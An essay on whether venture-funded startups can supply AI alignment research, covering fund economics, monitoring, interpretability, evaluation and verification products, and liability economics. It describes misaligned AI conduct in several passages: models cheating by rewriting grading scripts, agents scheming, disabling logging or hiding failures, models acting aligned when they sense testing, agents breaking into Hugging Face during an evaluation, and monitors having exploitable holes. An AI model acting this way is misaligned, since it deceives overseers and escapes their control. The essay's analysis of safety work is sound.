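# Venture funding for AI alignment startups: whether markets can supply safety research

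## How venture capital works and why it turned to AI alignment

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies for a share of ownership, relying on the few that become very valuable for their returns. Until recently, venture capital had little to do with alignment research. AI developers, charitable foundations and governments paid for most of it, and the researchers worked at big AI companies, universities or nonprofits. Around 2023, some founders and investors began to argue that startups could sell safety tools at a profit and pay for part of the research that way. But a profit alone is not enough for venture investors, who need companies that could become very valuable.

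### What alignment researchers do, and who has paid them

Engineers train a modern AI model on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour. The model develops abilities and habits that nobody deliberately gave it and nobody can identify by reading its code. Much alignment research is about finding out what those habits are.

An evaluation tests what a model can or will do. For example, a tester might give a model a programming task that cannot be solved honestly, leave the grading script editable, and run the test five hundred times. The share of runs in which the model rewrites the script without saying that it could not solve the task roughly measures how readily it cheats. Other evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network.

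Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model works internally. A model turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. For example, a model might sort photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous and get nearly all of them right. By recording its internal numbers, a researcher might discover that one group of them rises whenever a ruler appears in the picture, and that the model relies on this group to label a mole cancerous. It would have learned to do so because doctors tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them. Accuracy tests on photographs from the same clinics could easily miss this.

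Monitoring means watching what a model does once people are using it. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, has a grant to build monitors for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes these as "black box" monitors, meaning that they use what an agent writes and does, not its internals. They look for scheming, which is when an agent covertly pursues aims its developers never gave it. If an agent told to tidy a company's files began copying passwords, such a monitor should raise an alarm.

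The donors behind that grant are fairly representative of those who fund this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has an AI Safety Fund. According to Meridian (2023), which took over running the fund, the first $10 million or so came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, two American foundations, and the technology investors Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The December 2025 round gave 11 grantees a little over $5 million in total. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrow, urgent projects. Foundations have spent more on their own. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which took applications until April 2025 and covered anything from computing credits to founding new research organisations. Britain, the European Union and the United States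 have public research bodies in the field, and the large AI developers employ their own alignment teams.

These sums are small compared with overall spending on AI. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an early survey of commercial openings by the nonprofit research group Apart, put investment in AI development at more than $67 billion a year and spending on AI safety at $250 million. Those figures are now out of date, but one reader's objection to them is still relevant. The reader suggested that a lot of the $67 billion already went on reliability, security, monitoring and oversight, and Apart agreed. Some of what an alignment researcher would count as safety work is ordinary product development for a company with customers, and the hope for a market comes from that overlap.

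### Inside a venture fund

A venture fund raises money from university endowments, pension funds and other institutions, called limited partners. Each commits a sum that the fund's managers can draw on as they find companies to back. Limited partners could buy shares on the stock market instead, so they expect a higher return in exchange for the risk and the long wait. According to *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (2016), a glossary from the large Californian venture firm a16z, if the main American share index returned 7% a year over ten years, limited partners would look for at least 12 to 15% a year from their venture funds.

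Most venture funds last ten years, according to the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025). Managers make new investments in the first two to four years. After that they mostly put more money into the companies that are doing well, and by year eight they may be looking to sell quickly. Even a good research programme fits this timetable badly if it needs fifteen years to produce results.

The fund gets shares in return for its money, but its percentage of the company shrinks when the company issues new shares to other investors, which is called dilution. Say the fund buys 20% of a company at the start. The company later needs more cash and sells new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged total. Each earlier shareholder's percentage falls to four-fifths of what it was, so the fund's 20% becomes 16%. Two more rounds like that bring it down to about 10%. Investors accept dilution because a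 tenth of a very large company is worth more than a fifth of a small one. Founders lose votes as well as percentages, which is why Apart advised safety founders to take investment late.

A venture fund turns its shares in a private company into money through an exit, which is a sale or stock-market listing, and most companies never have a good one. The best public figures cover just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014 by funds that Horsley Bridge, a large limited partner, had invested in. Evans's *In praise of failure* reports that about half returned less than the fund had put in, while 6% returned at least ten times the investment and produced about 60% of all returns. Those 6% received only 4.5% of the money invested, according to Dixon (2015) in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*. Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on more of their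 deals than good funds did. Horsley Bridge presumably chose its funds with care, so these results may be better than is typical; the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute puts the share of startups that fail to return their investors' capital at 75%.

According to Evans, venture funds aim to return three to five times their capital. At the low end, a $100 million fund would aim to return $300 million. That target is more modest than it looks, because managers commonly take 2% of the fund a year in fees, which over ten years could leave only $80 million to invest, and then a fifth of the profit. Out of $300 million, the limited partners would keep about $260 million. The share index, at 7% a year over the same ten years, would have given them $197 million with far less risk.

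If the fund holds 10% of each company at exit, it needs exits worth $3 billion in total. Suppose it backs thirty companies and its results follow the Horsley Bridge pattern. Two companies then bring in $180 million, so they must sell for a total of $1.8 billion, or $900 million each. The other twenty-eight have to bring in $120 million, even though half the portfolio loses money. Since the managers cannot know beforehand which two will succeed, they have to ask whether each company could plausibly be worth nearly a billion dollars.

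A consultancy that tests AI models for a fee and earns a profit of $5 million a year is a good business for its owners, but it would do little for the fund. A buyer might pay ten times its yearly profit, or $50 million, and the fund's 10% stake would bring in $5 million, one-sixtieth of what it needs. If the fund backed thirty such consultancies and none failed, selling its stakes would bring in $150 million, which is less than it would have made from the share index. If half of them failed, it would get $75 million and lose money, even with fifteen healthy businesses in its portfolio. Dividends of half a million dollars a year from each survivor would help, but they would not get the fund near its target. Consultancies are hard to grow because doubling revenue takes roughly twice as many experts, and experts in AI safety are scarce, whereas a software company can serve its thousandth customer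 for almost nothing.

Economists have noticed the same filter outside AI. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, worry about the "very narrow band" of innovations that suit venture investors, and about how few investors decide where much of the money goes. Alignment research can therefore be useful, and even profitable, and still not interest a venture fund.

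Unlike a venture fund, a foundation that makes a grant takes no shares and expects no money back, so it can pay for a study whose results are all published free online. But it can also stop paying, and its budget does not grow when the work goes well. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This legal form supplies no money by itself, but venture funds can and do buy shares in such companies. Directors have room to turn down profitable work that would damage the public purpose, but the fund still needs the same returns.

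### From a list of company ideas to dedicated funds

On 14 December 2023 Eric Ho posted a list of possible companies on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers use. He had left RippleMatch, a recruiting-software company he co-founded, because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), which he calls a "brain dump", covers most of what safety startups have since tried to sell. It lists software for testing language models, red-teaming as a service (in which specialists attack a model to find its weak points), audits, monitoring tools, test environments for agents, interpretability software, and data labelling by experts. Ho also proposes a company that automates some job, such as a recruiter's first telephone interview, with a product that could not work without safety research.

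Ho thought that venture money would let such organisations grow beyond what donors would fund, though he granted that any one venture-backed company will probably fail. Based on finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that customers might spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. That estimate covers compliance in general, not alignment specifically.

In the list's section on audits, Ho thought like an investor. He separated checking that a company complies with a set of rules from testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. He judged that the compliance auditor would be "the better business" because it scales, while testing for dangerous capabilities would stay largely manual for some time. Testing therefore has the consultancy problem, although it bears more directly on catastrophic risk. Ho also expected any evaluations company to compete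 with nonprofits that did the same work for free.

A reply from Apollo Research, posted under the list, extended the worry with the example of a company that sets out to evaluate the most advanced models. The company soon learns that only a few developers make them, and that many other firms would pay well for tests of their own, much less dangerous, applications. Each step towards serving those firms is easy to justify at the time. Another commenter answered that this showed only that one could do better alignment work without having to think about profit. That is true, but it is little help to a researcher who has no other source of funds. Ho said that the way a company earns its money should match its mission as closely as possible, and he recommended incorporating as a public benefit corporation. He wrote that stronger safeguards might be preferable in principle, but that investors would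 avoid anything unusual after the turmoil at OpenAI the month before, when a nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive and then had to take him back.

Ho went on to lead Goodfire, an interpretability company. Another forum post, *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?*, also suggested founding companies to do audits, arguing that funders were turning away most projects and that researchers could earn several times as much elsewhere. *There should be more alignment driven startups* argued that safety founders raised too little money too late because they were reluctant to act like founders.

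Ho mentioned a few organisations already "popping up" to fund companies of this kind, and a reader pointed him to Lionheart Ventures. St Anne's College's *Lionheart Ventures* notes that the firm invests in mental health technology as well as AI. Juniper Ventures, which launched its first fund in 2024, invests only in AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to give others grounds for trusting them. DNV, a Norwegian company that has long certified ships and industrial equipment, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. Apollo Research was one of that fund's first three investments.

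In 2025 Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, opened the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, with initial investments of $100,000, as McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. Ralston believes that safety earns trust and that trust helps companies sell, as it did for airlines. But in *How profits can drive AI safety*, he lists existential threats from misaligned systems among the dangers "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and calls for public investment and sustained alignment research to address them. The companies he names from his own portfolio work on other problems: one verifies where in the world an AI computation takes place, one develops insurance standards for AI agents, and one defends small businesses against hackers.

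## What counts as an alignment product

An alignment product is a tool or service that customers pay for and that also reduces the risk from more capable future AI systems. A lot of software sold as AI safety meets only the first condition. In January 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, published a definition strict enough to tell the two apart. Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation with its own product team at the time, so he has a commercial interest in the definition.

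*The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines such products as those that "both meaningfully increase AGI safety and are profitable". Hobbhahn uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that could competently run a research project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He is less sure the idea holds for systems far beyond that level.

### Five requirements and a test

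Hobbhahn wants a product to speed up safety work "directly and differentially". The second requirement is harder to meet, because the product must help safety work more than it helps capabilities work. Software that halves the time needed to run any experiment would help an alignment team, but it would help a team making the model more capable at least as much. A commenter on the essay, who was thinking of building safety monitors, proposed the stricter test of whether the same product could be built by the capabilities team of a company that cares about safety only as far as it is profitable.

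A product should also be "on the path to AGI", meaning its maker has a clear hypothesis about why it would help with much more capable systems. Hobbhahn's example is an interpretability tool that does not depend on any one model design. Whether such hypotheses are true is a separate question, and he admits that nearly everything depends on the answer.

Hobbhahn also wants products that make deploying AI agents safer, for example through monitoring. He counts interpretability as an alignment product, although an interpretability tool used only in the laboratory does little for deployment. He heads his list "Desiderata / Requirements", so presumably a product can be weak on one item if it is strong on the others.

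The requirement that looks hardest to keep meeting is that improving the product for customers should also improve the safety of the most capable models. If customers complain about false alarms from a monitor for AI agents, its maker has a reason to make it more accurate, which also helps safety. But customers may equally ask for charts of which agents finish the most work. The monitor's records can supply those charts too, and Hobbhahn warns that such capability analysis could prove more profitable than the safety monitoring.

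Finally, the product must make money, though not necessarily enough to interest a venture fund.

As questions about a particular product, the requirements come to something like this:

1. If a team that only wants a more capable model got hold of the product, would it gain less than a safety team would?
2. Can the seller explain why the product would still work on a much more capable model, including one that is trying to defeat it?
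3. What does a buyer do differently, such as blocking an action or holding back a release, that makes a dangerous outcome less likely?
4. If the company built everything its largest customers asked for next year, would the product be better at dealing with a misaligned system?
5. Do customers pay more than the product costs to make and sell?

The part of the test about defeating the product goes further than Hobbhahn does. It is included because a capable, misaligned model might try to evade whatever is checking it, unlike an ordinary software fault. Only the question about costs has an answer that an accountant could confirm. The answer to the question about customers' requests can change from year to year, even if the product keeps its name.

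### Tools for examining a model

Hobbhahn expects five fields to suit alignment products: interpretability, evaluations, red-teaming, the monitoring and control of agents, and computer security. In an essay for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, Mawby and Landes group products by their place in the AI industry. Developers of the most capable models might use interpretability tools, evaluation software and formal verification. Firms that build applications on those models might want content screening or red-teaming, and large organisations that use AI for critical work might want monitoring and hallucination detection. Mawby and Landes add a group for audits, certification and insurance. Some of these products, such as hallucination detection, would probably fail the test. The developers of the most capable models are the buyers closest to the danger, and there are fewer of them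 than of any other kind of buyer.

Eric Ho's company Goodfire sells an interpretability platform called Silico. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico is meant for companies that train or adapt models of any type, and it includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Silico breaks a model's internal numbers into features, which are patterns that a person can name, and shows which features contributed to a prediction. This could let a company discover, before a hospital does, that its model for classifying moles relies on rulers in the photos.

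A misaligned system poses a harder version of the same problem. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may give the same answers as one that behaves well for good reasons, and the two may differ only in their internals. Nobody can yet tell them apart reliably. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an interpretability researcher reports not yet having seen a lie detector worth trusting. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that attempts to build one from features generally did no better than simpler methods. More encouraging results came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated from a preliminary audit of one open model that the large majority of its neurons had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls this important work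 but thinks people got too excited about it.

The question about capability is a problem for Silico. Goodfire tells customers that the internals that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable", which is a good sales argument but an odd one for a safety product. The company also wants to use interpretability to steer training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text teaches both habits. Goodfire's method breaks each training step into named features, so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate talk. Using the same method to remove deceit would be direct alignment work.

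Critics want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they remain an independent check on the model. A model trained to satisfy a lie detector might become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that such pressure eventually degrades any technique. Goodfire responds with an experiment in which it trained a model to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The training used a probe, a small detector that reads one property from a model's internal numbers. Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that training could not change what the probe was reading. Hallucinations fell, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This is evidence against the claim that training always breaks the tool, but hallucinations are mistakes, and a model that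 was concealing its aims could respond to training quite differently. Goodfire also suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. Silico has a much stronger case as an alignment product if customers actually reserve a second set for testing.

An alignment product also needs customers, and *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* counts only about five potential ones among the leading developers. It argues that a developer would probably not pay more than $25 million for a technique, because it could rediscover most of them itself. Companies that adapt openly available models look like a better market, although their models are probably not the ones that alignment researchers worry about most.

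Evaluations come as a service or as software. Apollo Research provides the service, and its *About Apollo* reports that it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Software can automate the repetitive work of generating test cases, running them and sorting the results. Hobbhahn praises two such tools, Inspect and Docent. Both come from non-profit organisations, so a company selling this software would compete with rivals that don't need to make a profit.

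A good evaluation gives a developer grounds to change or delay a model before releasing it, but models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight. Apollo has made evaluations its second priority, behind research on how scheming arises, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next ones will do. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, Apollo argued that testing a finished model could not have caught this behaviour because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies with the access of an employee. An outside firm can charge for that work, but it can't sell it as a standard product to many customers.

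Apollo has also done red-teaming. In 2026 it ran one pilot with Anthropic and another with OpenAI, testing the monitors that decide whether a coding agent may take its next action. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* reports that Apollo found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitor and that the two companies are working on repairs. A misaligned agent might have used any hole that a human attacker finds, so better attacks serve both the customer and safety. Like the evaluations, though, these campaigns take expert labour, and after the second pilot Apollo decided to concentrate on embedded evaluators. Hobbhahn hopes automatic attacks will replace much of that labour in the field that includes companies such as Gray Swan, which he places between red-teaming and computer security.

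### Tools for watching and containing it

Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious candidate for an alignment product, though he says nobody has verified this in practice. Apollo's monitor, Watcher, supervises coding agents, which write and run software with access to a company's files. Apollo aims it at security teams and engineers.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes the version of Watcher that blocks agents' actions. Out of every thousand actions by agents inside Apollo, fixed rules settle about 550, for instance by letting an agent read a file. A cheap language model reviews the rest and passes about 60 to a more expensive model for the final decision. Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand. The models score each action from 1 to 10 by how much control the user would lose, or has evidently already lost, and the customer chooses the score at which blocking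 starts.

Apollo tested Watcher, its monitor for coding agents, by planting failures of known severity in records of real coding sessions, which gave Watcher 1,965 actions to judge. Watcher caught 92.9% of the serious failures, including all those in the two most severe grades, and blocked none of the harmless actions. It added 3 to 5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo sells Watcher, and it both reported these figures and chose which failures to plant. An agent that had worked out what Watcher looks for would be harder to catch.

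Watcher's scoring covers two kinds of lost control. An agent might publish a password, which does damage whatever the reason. Or it might turn off the logging that lets people see what it's doing, which suggests that the user's wishes no longer guide it. Apollo says that most failures today are of the first kind, and expects signs of the second to become the main problem as agents work for longer on their own. If so, Watcher does about as well as a product can on the question about customers' requests, because customers who buy it to protect passwords are also paying for practice on the failures that alignment researchers care about.

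The commenter who was considering building monitors had a different worry, that a "safety monitor" might only make AI reliable enough for more companies to use, and so make it more profitable to develop. Apollo replied that monitors would probably make commercial uses more effective, but doubted that they would advance the most capable models, since hundreds of people at the developers already work full time on advancing them. The commenter responded that not all of those people work on monitors. Neither side had numbers, which would be hard to get.

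Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes Sequent's product, Alan. Engineers write a rule in plain language, such as "no user may withdraw more than their balance." An AI system searches for a proof that the code obeys the rule, and HOL4, a separate program that contains no AI, checks every step. Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. For one type of Curve's pools of deposits, Alan has proved that no user can take more than a set limit through any actions in any order.

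Formal verification is attractive for alignment because a correct proof does not weaken as attackers get cleverer. A very capable AI system trying to drain the pool through its code would face the same limit as a human thief. But Alan proves things about ordinary programs. Nobody knows how to write "this model has no hidden aims" as a mathematical specification, so formal verification can at present harden the software around a model but cannot show that the model itself is aligned. It also protects only against violations of the rules that somebody wrote down. Ramana Kumar, Sequent's co-founder, studied this problem at Google DeepMind, where he worked on how AI systems follow the letter of a rule but miss its purpose. Sequent's customers may not lead it towards alignment, however, because a cryptocurrency exchange will want proofs about exchanges.

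Security for AI developers mainly protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. OPAQUE, a company that protects data and models while a chip is using them, has published a standard under which weights unlock only on approved hardware. Most buyers would presumably want this as protection against spies and thieves, but the same restriction would also apply to a misaligned model that copied itself to outside machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The standard also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while running on the hardware where it is supposed to be.

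Hardware can also provide evidence of where a model runs. Nvidia, which makes most of the relevant chips, plans to require cloud companies outside the United States to run its verification tool (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an earlier, optional version, which estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Light travels about 186 miles in a thousandth of a second, so if a reply arrives within that time, the chip can be at most 93 miles away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Real networks add further delays, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 20 miles at best. The chip identifies itself with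 a secret key, which somebody with physical access might extract and use elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical peculiarities instead, which has worked in small tests.

Other products record how a model runs. OPAQUE (2026), with AMD, Intel and others, announced a common format for tamper-evident records of what software ran, which policies applied and which tools an agent used. Lucid Computing, a fifteen-person startup, sells cryptographic proof of where a model ran, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

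Tracking chip location mainly helps enforce export rules, and it gives no information about a model's behaviour. A record of how a model ran is more useful for alignment, because it could show that the model in use is the one evaluators tested and that nobody, including the model, had switched off its monitor. The 2025 paper *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also considers chips that could enforce a limit on how many of them work together. That would matter for alignment if governments decided to restrict very large training runs.

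### Security, compliance and reliability

Suppose that an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. If a hacker hid an instruction in a document that the agent read, the company needed better AI security. The agent may instead have misread a folder name, which is a reliability problem. If the deletion broke a data-protection rule, compliance software should have flagged it whatever the cause. But if the agent failed at its task and deleted the records to hide the failure, the company has an alignment problem and may not find out.

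A good reliability tool can be a poor alignment tool. Accidental errors, such as misreading a folder name, occur more or less at random, so a tool that catches 95 out of 100 in testing should catch about as many in use. A deceptive agent can wait to misbehave until nobody is checking, so the tool's test results may not predict how often it will catch one. Compliance software has a similar weakness, since a system can obey every rule while pursuing an aim that no rule mentions.

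AI security is closer to alignment because security engineers already assume an opponent who adapts. They usually picture that opponent as a person, but some of their defences would also restrict a misaligned model. Hobbhahn gives the example of access controls that a company installs against malicious insiders.

Security is also easier to sell. A reader of the BlueDot essay advised safety founders to start by selling security, because companies already worry about the security of their AI systems and pay to protect them. Apollo seems to agree. Its website describes Watcher as an "AI security tool", while *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* stresses that Watcher, unlike most such tools, also looks for deception and for attempts to undermine oversight. Buyers comparing security products may see little difference between those that do this and those that don't.

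### Some hard cases

Among the borderline products, the easiest to classify is a filter that rewrites a chatbot's text to meet compliance rules, which is compliance software rather than an alignment product. A bank might use one to turn "this fund will earn 8%" into a sentence that its regulator allows. White Circle, which sells a platform for controlling AI systems, does something similar by checking a model's inputs and outputs against policies that each customer writes. The filter makes a bank's chatbot less likely to mislead people, which is worth paying for. But a model with hidden aims could operate behind it every day without writing a forbidden sentence, and customers will ask for more rules and more languages, neither of which would help to expose such a model. White Circle says that its platform can also stop an agent from carrying out malicious instructions such as deleting files,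 and that function has a better claim to be an alignment product.

Jailbreak detectors are harder to classify. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, became known in 2024 for writing one that worked on every major model. A detector that looks for suspicious wording in prompts protects the model from its users, so it is a security product. It would have nothing to detect if a model misbehaved without such a prompt. Hobbhahn agrees that the problems companies pay to solve, including jailbreaks, mostly do not overlap with scheming, but he hopes some methods will carry over. A detector that reads a model's internals might be an example, since *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes probes for misuse as the only important use of internals so far. Engineers who learn to build such probes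 could adapt them to detect deception, but until they have tried, the product should be classed as security.

A training environment is a set of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises and improves. AI developers want these environments badly, and Hobbhahn says they tempt companies that start out selling safety evaluations, because they bring in more money. An environment of ordinary programming tasks makes models better at programming, so it fails the capability criterion.

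But suppose the environment contains tasks with no honest solution and rewards a model for admitting that it's stuck instead of cheating. Alignment researchers want models to learn this, but it also makes them more useful. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* counts preventing this kind of cheating as both safety and capability work. The more serious difficulty is that the model may learn to be honest only in tasks that resemble those in the environment. Such an environment could count as an alignment product if its seller also had a test that the model had never trained on, and used it to show that the honesty carried over. Without that test, a customer could count on good behaviour only under known conditions.

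Many evaluations measure capability and danger together, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Irregular, another company on Hobbhahn's list, builds evaluations and products involving both AI and computer security. A developer can use the same score to decide whether to restrict a model or to track its engineers' progress, so whether the evaluation counts as safety work depends on what the buyer does with the result. It serves safety if the developer has committed to adding safeguards above a certain score. If the engineers run it every week to see which training method raises the score fastest, it serves capability research, and the seller may earn more from it than before. A contract could forbid that use, though the seller would have difficulty enforcing it.

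### Research that has no product

Hobbhahn thinks that market feedback would harm some research, because an organisation with nothing to sell would have to switch to work that sells. He includes almost all theory in this group, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. He would not want theoretical groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to become businesses. A proof about when capable systems resist correction might be very valuable in ten years, but no company has a use for it now, and a customer could not tell from experience whether it was any good.

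Some experimental research has the same problem. Apollo's scheming team wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. The answers would matter to every developer, but Apollo could not add either one to Watcher as a feature. Apollo's product and research help each other only in monitoring, where customers' use of Watcher shows researchers what agents do in practice.

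Hobbhahn also excludes most governance work. He can imagine consultancies that help companies or governments manage AI, but he thinks it's too hard to build products for this work. He would leave it to nonprofits or to small teams that a larger organisation shields from having to make a profit. Apollo has such a team, which advises on policy and writes about subjects such as how developers use their most advanced models internally. Legislators and officials most need to read that work, and charging them for it would mainly reduce the number who do.

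Chip location is a partial exception, because export rules created a need for a measurement, which can be sold as a product. Someone still had to work out beforehand what to measure and why. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, compared possible methods and found delay-based ones the most promising. The institute had only a paper, whereas Nvidia can build a tool of that kind into the terms on which it sells chips.

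## Why a market may supply too little safety research

Even when a company could sell its safety research as a product, the research may earn far less than it is worth to the public. Suppose a startup could build a monitor for AI agents for $10 million. Twenty companies would each pay $300,000 for it, about what they would save by avoiding deleted files and leaked passwords. Suppose also that their agents together have a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, such as a long power grid failure, and that the monitor would cut this chance to 0.9%. The monitor would prevent an expected $100 million in disaster losses, but the startup would earn only $6 million from it, less than it cost to build.

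Without the monitor, the expected loss from the disaster (its probability multiplied by its size) is $1 billion. With the monitor, the probability falls to 0.9% and the expected loss to $900 million, so the monitor is worth $100 million to society, not counting the files and passwords. But the startup would take in only $6 million and lose $4 million, so a venture fund should turn it down. These figures are invented, and estimates of the real probability differ enormously, but the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate. If the disaster were one-fifth as likely, the monitor would still be worth $20 million, twice what it costs.

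### Harm to outsiders

Most of the monitor's value is an externality, a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. In a power outage, most of the affected homes and hospitals would not belong to the twenty buyers, so the buyers have no commercial reason to pay to protect them.

The people at risk could in theory pay instead. If the disaster would cost 100 million people $1,000 each, the monitor is worth $1 to each of them. But collecting $1 from each person might cost more than $1, and anyone who refused to pay would get the same protection as everyone else. Economists call this kind of good a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep from people who don't pay.

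Markets supply safety better when the person harmed is the customer. A shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy can change suppliers, but a hospital that loses power because of someone else's AI agent has no contract to cancel. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure adds to the threat of lawsuits for product accidents and small risks, but does too little to discipline companies over catastrophes that harm outsiders.

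A developer would also suffer from a catastrophe, because customers and governments might turn against it and its competitors. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant that damaged the whole industry's reputation. A developer that prevents such an accident protects its competitors' reputations along with its own but cannot charge them for it. Trout adds that developers are racing for market share, which pulls research money away from safety, and that the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and the paper recommends insurance, but these observations would hold whatever the remedy.

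### Harm larger than a company can pay for

Courts can make whoever harms outsiders pay for the harm. If the twenty companies knew they would have to pay for the whole disaster, each would face a twentieth of the expected loss, or $50 million. Each would then pay up to $5 million for a monitor that cut this loss by a tenth, and the startup could earn far more than its $10 million cost.

Liability works only if the companies have enough money to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when they don't. Somebody with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to avoid that accident than one costing $30,000. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

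An AI developer worth $50 billion might build a model that could cause $1 trillion of harm. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so if it cares only about profit, it ignores the other $950 billion, or 95% of the harm. If the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the public's expected loss is $1 billion a year and the developer's is $50 million. A safety programme that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the public's expected loss by $500 million a year, but the developer's by only $25 million. The developer would reject the programme even if it faced damages of $2 trillion, because it still could not lose more than $50 billion.

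The same applies to the monitor's twenty buyers if each is worth $5 billion. Each can lose only a twentieth of the $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit adds $250,000 to what each will pay, instead of $5 million. With the $300,000 for files and passwords, each buyer will pay $550,000, and the startup's revenue will be $11 million. That is barely enough to get the monitor built. A monitor that cost $12 million would not be built, even though it would be worth more than eight times its cost.

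The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking the required care removes its liability. Suppose the developer's safety programme cost $40 million a year instead of $100 million. The developer would still refuse it under strict liability, since the programme would save it only $25 million. If a negligence rule required the programme, the developer would accept, because complying would save it the full $50 million expected loss. But the court would have to know what counts as adequate care, and there is no settled standard for advanced AI.

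Whether real developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. Trout asks whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller AI companies probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have refused. Those judgements date from 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a $20 billion claim now looks affordable. A trillion-dollar claim still looks unaffordable, because a valuation is not cash and the disaster would probably destroy much of the company's value.

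Companies could buy liability insurance, but Shavell explains that those with few assets often won't, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For someone with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of cover, that share would be 70%. Trout expects that existing policies cover most of the small accidents that AI causes today. Those policies almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, failures of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

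An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes holding developers liable up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves and requiring them to insure against that liability. Compulsory insurance should make developers take more of the harm into account, because riskier developers would pay higher premiums. Shavell warns, however, that it can backfire if the insurer cannot tell how careful a company is. The company then pays the same premium however careful it is, and no longer risks even its own assets. An insurer would find it much harder to check whether a model has hidden aims than whether a factory has sprinklers.

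### Findings that anyone can use

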